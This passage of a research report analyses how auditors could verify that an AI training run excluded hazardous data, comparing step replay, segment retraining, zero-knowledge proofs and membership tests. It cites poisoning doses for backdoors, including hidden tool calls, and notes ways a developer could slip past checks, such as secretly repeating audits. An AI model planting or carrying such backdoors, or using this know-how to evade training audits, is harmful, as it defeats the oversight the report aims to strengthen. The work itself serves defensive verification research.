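The overhead is lowest when r = √(e × p / (2γ)). For example, if saving adds 5% to a training step and p is 1%, the program should save at about every third step. This would cut the overhead from 5% to 2.7%, not counting the replay of the selected steps themselves.

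The system puts most of the burden on the developer. Training takes 19% longer, which is a lot for a commercial run, though the auditor does far less work than in segment retraining. Nobody has shown that the overhead would stay this low in a run on thousands of GPUs.

### What the auditor has to trust

The recording program runs on machines the developer controls, so the record is reliable only to the extent that the program resists tampering. Liu and Sharma obfuscate its code to make it hard to reverse-engineer, and they assume that the developer can't forge or modify it. They tested this by giving an AI agent a copy of the program and asking it to produce a false record, which it failed to do in eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and a large company or a government could put far more effort into an attack. The program also runs in the same environment as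 the developer's code, and they describe their protection against interference there as "best-effort".

The auditor must also limit the size of the update program, the code that carries out each training step, because the program could otherwise contain training text. The 420,000 tokens that installed a backdoor would take up about 0.9 megabytes as uncompressed token numbers, and compression could reduce this, so a limit of several megabytes would be too high.

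Finally, the model's starting state must contain no undeclared information. For a model trained from scratch, the auditor can regenerate the random starting weights from the declared seed. A fine-tuned model's starting weights may already contain hazardous knowledge, so an exclusion claim needs a record from the start of pretraining.

### Replay by someone else

An outside party could instead do the replaying in the mutually trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart propose. They list such facilities among the mechanisms whose development should start early, and say that most of the verification methods they survey need years of research. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes machines without network connections. Several different trusted machines would repeat the same work, and the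 operators would wipe the machines' memory.

Such a replay would take about the same share of the original training compute as the share of steps it covers, and building and guarding the facility would cost extra. It also needs a saved state to start from. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so reaching a randomly chosen step would take about 500 steps of retraining on average. The auditor would therefore do better to check every step along the way, which makes the method similar to segment retraining.

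SciCheck, from Nguyen and colleagues, uses a second scientist as the verifier. The developer commits to the checkpoints from one pass through the data by publishing a hash that covers them all, and the verifier repeats ten random stretches of 50 training steps. If a share s of the stretches is false and the verifier checks n of them, the run passes with probability at most (1 − s)ⁿ. With 10% of the run fabricated, that limit is 35% for ten checks, and the researchers measured pass rates of 31% to 49% depending on the model. The verifier would need 29 checks for a 95% chance of catching this.

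If the verifier chooses a fixed number of stretches to check and reveals each one as training proceeds, the developer knows after the last one that nobody will check the remaining steps. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding independently for each stretch whether to check it, as Witnesses does for single steps.

SciCheck also compares statistics about the training updates with those from the verifier's own run. The researchers relied on the replay to check fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics, because none of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish these from honest runs. The replay took at most 1.4 seconds, but the verifier's own run brought the total computation to 1.5 to 2.3 times that of one retraining. The researchers tested for unauthorized data using only corrupted examples, such as false labels, and did not test hidden extra documents.

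### Proofs that need no trusted machine

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal for training as proving that a model was trained correctly on a dataset the developer has committed to, while revealing nothing more about the model or the dataset. An auditor could check the proof quickly, without trusting the developer's machines or owning a data centre, but producing the proof takes far more computing than checking it.

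Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain why in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. AI hardware uses numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while the proofs use exact arithmetic on numbers of up to about 256 bits. The proof must also cover every intermediate value in the calculation. For a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values total about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory, although the software can process one layer at a time.

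That figure comes from *VeriLoRA* (2025), which proves training steps of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, each proof took 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Even at 249 seconds each, proving all of Pythia's 143,000 steps would take more than a year on one GPU, and a pretraining step requires far more computation because it updates every weight using 1,024 sequences.

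Proofs that cover updates to all the weights have so far involved much smaller models. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues list 882 seconds per step for Kaizen, a system tested on an image model with 10.1 million parameters. Other designs may be much faster. Liu and Sharma quote less than a second per step at 10 million parameters for *zkDL* (2023). Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that such proofs could work for the largest models, though Liu and Sharma describe that proposal as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

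Proving only a random sample of steps would reduce the computing required. If proof took 1,000 times as much computing as training, proving 1% of steps would still take ten times as much as the run. Proving 0.1% would take as much as the run itself, but would raise the detection limit to about 3,000 affected steps. This could reveal a field of knowledge spread over 10,000 documents but would probably miss a 250-document backdoor. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs still reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

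The system from Liang and colleagues proves something that takes less computation, a finished checkpoint's loss on texts that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. By adding up measurements of the main operations, they estimate that a proof for 512 tokens would take 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. An auditor could use this to run a membership test without seeing the weights. However, this would not make the test more sensitive, and checking 10,000 standard documents on one 13-billion-parameter checkpoint would take a single GPU about 50 days.

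| Method | Reported cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and replay by Liu and Sharma | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters |
| SciCheck by Nguyen and colleagues | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | about 500,000 parameters |
| Replay in a trusted data centre | Share of steps replayed, plus the facility | Proposal only |
| Proof of full training steps (Kaizen) | 882 seconds per step | 10.1 million parameters |
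| Proof of LoRA fine-tuning steps (*VeriLoRA*) | 122 to 249 seconds per step | 13 billion parameters |

### Hazardous text in the declared data

All these methods can show that a model trained on the declared batches, but not that the batches are harmless. If a developer's filter missed 10,000 hazardous documents and the developer declared them with everything else, every replay would match.

The recorded hashes help only with documents the auditor already has. They match exact passages of at least L tokens, so a reworded or translated version of a document would produce no match. Finding hazardous text that nobody has listed requires examining the data. An auditor with full access can run a better filter over all of it, which looks practical, judging by how little compute the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* used.

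If the data must stay secret, an auditor could also use a zero-knowledge proof to verify a search for hazardous documents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. An auditor can then request the result of any function on the data and weights, such as the number of documents that a hazard classifier flags.

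Proving such a search over the entire dataset would take a great deal of computation, but a random sample might be enough to reveal a large leak. A Pythia-sized dataset of 300 billion tokens contains about 179 million standard documents. If 10,000 of them are hazardous, a sample of about 54,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At 41 seconds per 512 tokens, the fastest figure from Liang and colleagues, proving the search over this sample would take one GPU about 83 days. For 250 hazardous documents, the sample would have to be 40 times larger.

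Finding one hazardous document would not show that the developer lied, because every filter misses some. The auditor would have to estimate how many there are in total and compare that with the number implied by the developer's declared miss rate. The auditor and developer would also have to agree beforehand on a classifier and threshold, since these determine which biology texts count as hazardous.

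## One training run put through every check

A hypothetical developer trains a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, the size of the largest run by Souly and colleagues. It saves enough checkpoints to divide the run into 143 segments, as in Pythia, so each segment covers about 1.8 billion tokens and 1,000 training steps. The developer claims to have excluded hazardous biology, but the model also trained on some documents missing from the declared data.

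The table gives three possible amounts, at the standard length of 1,680 tokens per document.

| Undeclared documents | Tokens | Share of the run | Share of a segment, if one segment holds them all | Documents per segment, if they fall evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | 0.023% | about 2 |
| 10,000 | 16.8 million | 0.0065% | 0.92% | 70 |
| 1 million | 1.68 billion | 0.65% | 92% | 7,000 |

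If the documents fall evenly over the run, their share of each segment equals their share of the whole run.

### What each amount could teach

The evidence is firmest for a gibberish backdoor, which 250 documents were enough to create in models of exactly this size. The 250 documents would probably also teach the model a single fact if they all stated it. They are very unlikely to teach it a whole field of knowledge, because their 420,000 tokens are fewer than even the most favourable rough estimate of what that would take.

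Some triggered behaviours need more than 250 examples. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden tool calls, commands that an AI agent sends to other software. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of planted examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples reached a 90% success rate, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary the outcome depended on the random seed, and an auditor could not have spotted the backdoor from the training loss.

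The 10,000 documents match the starting estimate for a field of 1,000 facts, but other plausible inputs gave estimates from 320 to 100,000. The model might therefore become competent in the field or learn only scattered pieces of it.

A million documents is ten times the highest of those estimates, but it does not guarantee competence. The strict biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 34.5 million documents, and the model trained on them scored only about 8 to 12 percentage points higher on the biology questions than the model that wasn't. A million ordinary documents that mention biology might therefore teach a model fairly little, though a million chosen for their content could teach it far more.

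### The verdict of each check

In this example, the undeclared documents are spread evenly over the run. The auditor replays 1% of the training steps, retrains five randomly chosen segments, and runs a pooled membership test on a list of 100,000 hazardous papers. We assume the test has an AUC of 0.553 on a single document, which Hayes and colleagues found for their largest model, of about 1 billion parameters.

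The table shows whether each check would find the documents. "Measured" means researchers tested an addition that made up at least as large a share of a segment as these documents do, though always in a smaller model. "Calculated" means the answer comes from a formula. "Unknown" means the answer depends on a number nobody has measured.

| Check | 250 trigger documents | 10,000 documents on one field | 1 million documents on one field |
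|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization test | No (measured) | No (measured) | No (measured) |
| Weight change | No (calculated) | No (calculated) | No (calculated) |
| Segment retraining | No, distance 0.0013 (calculated) | Unknown, distance about 0.008 | Yes at a tolerance of 0.05, distance 0.08 (calculated) |
| Pooled membership test | No, because the list omits them (calculated) | Unknown, depends on the list | Yes, if they include at least half the list (calculated) |
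| Step replay | 92% chance (calculated) | Almost certainly (calculated) | Almost certainly (calculated) |

The memorization row is the most certain. Choi and colleagues saw no difference in that test after adding 50% more text to a GPT-2 segment, and here even a million documents add only 0.65% to each segment. That many documents would increase the weight change in each segment by only about 0.3%.

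The distances for segment retraining come from the random-walk model, in which the distance is about the square root of the undeclared share. With a tolerance of 0.05, the check would detect the million documents but miss the 10,000. Even with a tolerance of 0.01, it would narrowly miss the 10,000. Nobody has published the distance between honest repeats for a model of this size. The smallest addition that researchers have tested is 3.1% of a segment, nearly five times the million documents' share.

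The pooled membership test needs about 4,900 of the listed papers to be among the undeclared documents if the scores of different papers are independent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.001, it needs about 49,000. The 10,000 documents fall between these two numbers.

The step replay figures assume that each of the 250 documents falls in a different step. Liu and Sharma found that detection rates in their tests closely matched the same formula, but the largest model they trained had 2.02 billion parameters. The extra time and memory their system would need for a model with 13 billion parameters are unknown.

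Some results change if all the documents fall within one segment. For 10,000 documents, the predicted retraining distance rises to 0.096, which should be detectable, but an auditor who retrained five random segments would include that one only 3.5% of the time. A million documents would nearly double the segment's text and increase its weight change by about 39%, so the auditor would know which segment to retrain. Replaying 1% of steps would still detect the 250 documents 89% of the time if they fell at random among the segment's 1,000 steps.

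Running every check would take about 19% of the original training compute. The 19 honest repeats that set the retraining tolerance would account for about 13 percentage points, the five retrained segments for 3.5, the memorization tests for 1.3, the replayed steps for 1, and the pooled test for about 0.02. The total excludes the overhead of recording each step during training. More checks also produce more false alarms. If the memorization, retraining and pooled tests each wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, and their errors are independent, the auditor would wrongly flag about 14% of honest runs.

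### Inputs that change the verdict

The table gives the chance that step replay finds undeclared documents scattered over the run. The replay rate greatly affects this chance for backdoors but hardly changes it for documents that teach a field of knowledge.

| Share of steps replayed | 100 documents | 250 documents | 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 22% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 92% | nearly 100% |
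| 3% | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Segment retraining would benefit more from lower noise than from a larger budget. If the auditor could reproduce the developer's training exactly, the verdict in the first column would change from "no" to "almost certainly", because five random segments would include at least one of the 250 scattered documents 99.99% of the time.

The power of the pooled test depends on how many undeclared documents are on the auditor's list. The next table gives the number needed for 90% power.

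| Papers on the list | If scores are independent | If scores have a correlation of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,550 | 5,200 |
| 100,000 | 4,900 | 49,000 |
| 1 million | 15,600 | 490,000 |

Either way, the test would detect the 10,000 undeclared documents if the list consisted of exactly those documents, but not if they were scattered through a list of a million papers.

The audit depends on the comparison texts as much as on the list. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* compares the whole distribution of scores on the list with the scores of documents known to be absent from training. This could reveal a few unusually high scores that an average would hide. Testing each paper separately would be much harder, because in a list of 100,000 papers, one paper would need a p-value below 5 in 10 million to be significant at the 5% level. But the framework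 requires absent documents from the same distribution as the list, which may be hard to find in hazardous biology.

Saving checkpoints more often strengthens the signal only when the undeclared text is concentrated in a short stretch of training. If the developer saved one every 100 steps, 10,000 evenly scattered documents would still make up 0.0065% of each segment, and the predicted distance would stay at 0.008.

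### What counts as a material amount

The purpose of the audit determines whether any of these amounts is worth finding. Choi and colleagues define success differently for each of several purposes. To catch a developer that underreports its total training, a check has to detect training on more than k times the declared amount, with k above 1. Even a million documents would be irrelevant to that purpose. To catch training on a disallowed subject, a check has to detect an addition of k times the declared data, and they don't specify k. For the 10,000 documents, k would be 0.000065. If the question is whether the model trained on one particular text, a single document is worth finding.

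A developer could object that small additions do not matter when the filter already lets more hazardous text through. If the filter left 10,000 hazardous documents in the declared data, another 250 would raise the total by 2.5%. If learning grows with the logarithm of exposure, as it roughly did for invented facts, those 250 would add about 3.6% of the gain from doubling the hazardous text. Adding 10,000 documents would produce that full gain, and adding a million would produce between six and seven times as much.

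The objection is therefore reasonable for a few hundred ordinary documents and unconvincing for a million, and it does not apply to trigger documents. The auditor can publish an estimate of how many documents leaked, which the model's users can take into account, but cannot publish one for undeclared documents. A developer that relies on this argument weakens its own claim by admitting that the filter left enough hazardous text in the training data to make further additions unimportant.

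In the experiments, 100 planted documents had no measurable effect at any model size, and the hidden tool calls needed hundreds of examples. These results do not literally support the opposite argument, that every undeclared document matters because a backdoor is harmful at any size. Auditing to that standard would also take nearly as much compute as the training, since an auditor would have to replay 95% of the steps to have a 95% chance of detecting a single undeclared document.

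However, the auditor does not know which behaviour a hidden trigger might produce, and nobody tested pretraining doses between 100 and 250 documents. A cautious auditor could treat 100 as the smallest material amount, which would require replaying about 3% of the steps instead of 1.2%. A trigger that produces gibberish would mostly make the model useless to someone who typed it, but a trigger that makes an agent issue a hidden command could do much more damage, which may justify a higher replay rate.

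### Whether a modest chance of exposure is enough

Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will lie only if it thinks it is very likely to get away with it. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. Under this assumption, an audit can work without finding every violation, because the risk of exposure keeps most developers honest.

How large the risk has to be depends on the penalty. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) works this out for a party that gains G if one bad item escapes the audit and loses R if the auditor finds it. If p is the chance of detection, and the party cares only about its average gain, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

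p ≥ G / (G + R)

If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must be at least 9 times the gain, and if it is 5%, at least 19 times. In the worked run, replaying 1% of steps finds 250 scattered documents 92% of the time, so a penalty of about 9% of the gain would be enough. If the documents were all in one segment and the auditor only retrained five segments chosen at random, the penalty would have to be 28 times the gain, even if retraining the right segment always exposed them.

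The condition changes if honest developers also risk a penalty. When a check wrongly flags honest runs with probability α and the penalty is the same, honesty pays only if

R / G ≥ (1 − p) / (p − α)

At p = 10% and α = 5%, the penalty must be 18 times the gain instead of 9. For the memorization test, p is about equal to α when the developer only adds data, so no penalty would deter the developer. If a party can secretly repeat an audit and report only the attempt that passed, a 10% chance of detection falls to 0.001% after five attempts, and the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain. Repeating a 13-billion-parameter run in secret would be expensive, but the possibility is still a reason to count abandoned runs as failures, as Witnesses does.

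Detection can be likely enough to deter cheating without giving the assurance expected of an exclusion claim. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between two countries to restrain AI development. In the model, a roughly 32% chance of detecting a secret advance in time is enough to deter the country that is behind from cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. Reducing that success rate to 5% within the same 12 months would require nearly eight times as many findings per month. A regulator deciding whether a particular open-weight model is safe to release faces the same problem, because nobody can recall the model after a violation is found.

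Deterrence also works only on people who know about the violation and would bear the penalty. A developer that unknowingly bought a contaminated dataset cannot be deterred from using it. An employee who secretly plants a backdoor may not care about a fine on the company. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) designed the check in *PoTS* partly for this second case, so that a team supervisor could audit a colleague's training steps.

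### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured both the required dose and the detection limit on the same model, so every comparison in the worked run combines a dose from one set of models with a detection rate from another. Liu and Sharma come close, since they measured how often their system found inserted tokens. But they took the range of harmful doses from earlier poisoning research and did not test whether the inserted text changed their own models' behaviour.

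Seddik and colleagues measured how well backdoors worked and whether an audit could detect them in the same models, but only during fine-tuning. The models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. After each training step, the auditor repeats the step, updating only the last layer or layers, and compares the result with the reported weights. They say this reduces the work of checking by up to 70%. When 10% of each batch was poisoned, a backdoor that made models refuse ordinary requests worked between 16% and 56% of the time, against at most 2.5% in clean models. They report that the check reliably detects poisoning at this level. A second backdoor, which made models answer harmful requests, had little effect at the same dose.

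Those doses are much larger than a batch in the worked run would usually contain. Ten percent of one of its batches would be about 108 standard documents, whereas scattered trigger documents would usually appear one at a time, each making up about 0.09% of a batch. The results do not show whether the check would detect such a small share, or how many steps with a single trigger document a model would need to learn the behaviour.

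The missing experiment could be run at small scale. Researchers could train a 600-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens with 0, 100, 250, 1,000 or 10,000 planted documents, using three random seeds for each dose. Training compute grows with parameters times tokens, so all 15 runs together would take about 3% of the compute of the 13-billion-parameter run. The researchers would then run every check on the same checkpoints and plot the chance of learning and the chance of detection against the number of planted documents. One series could use trigger documents, and another could use medical papers, with exam questions to measure knowledge.

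Repeating the experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 35% of the large run's compute and give a first indication of whether the gap widens with scale. The researchers should also repeat honest segments at both sizes to measure the tolerance, since the lack of that measurement is the main reason nobody can say whether segment retraining would find the 10,000 documents.
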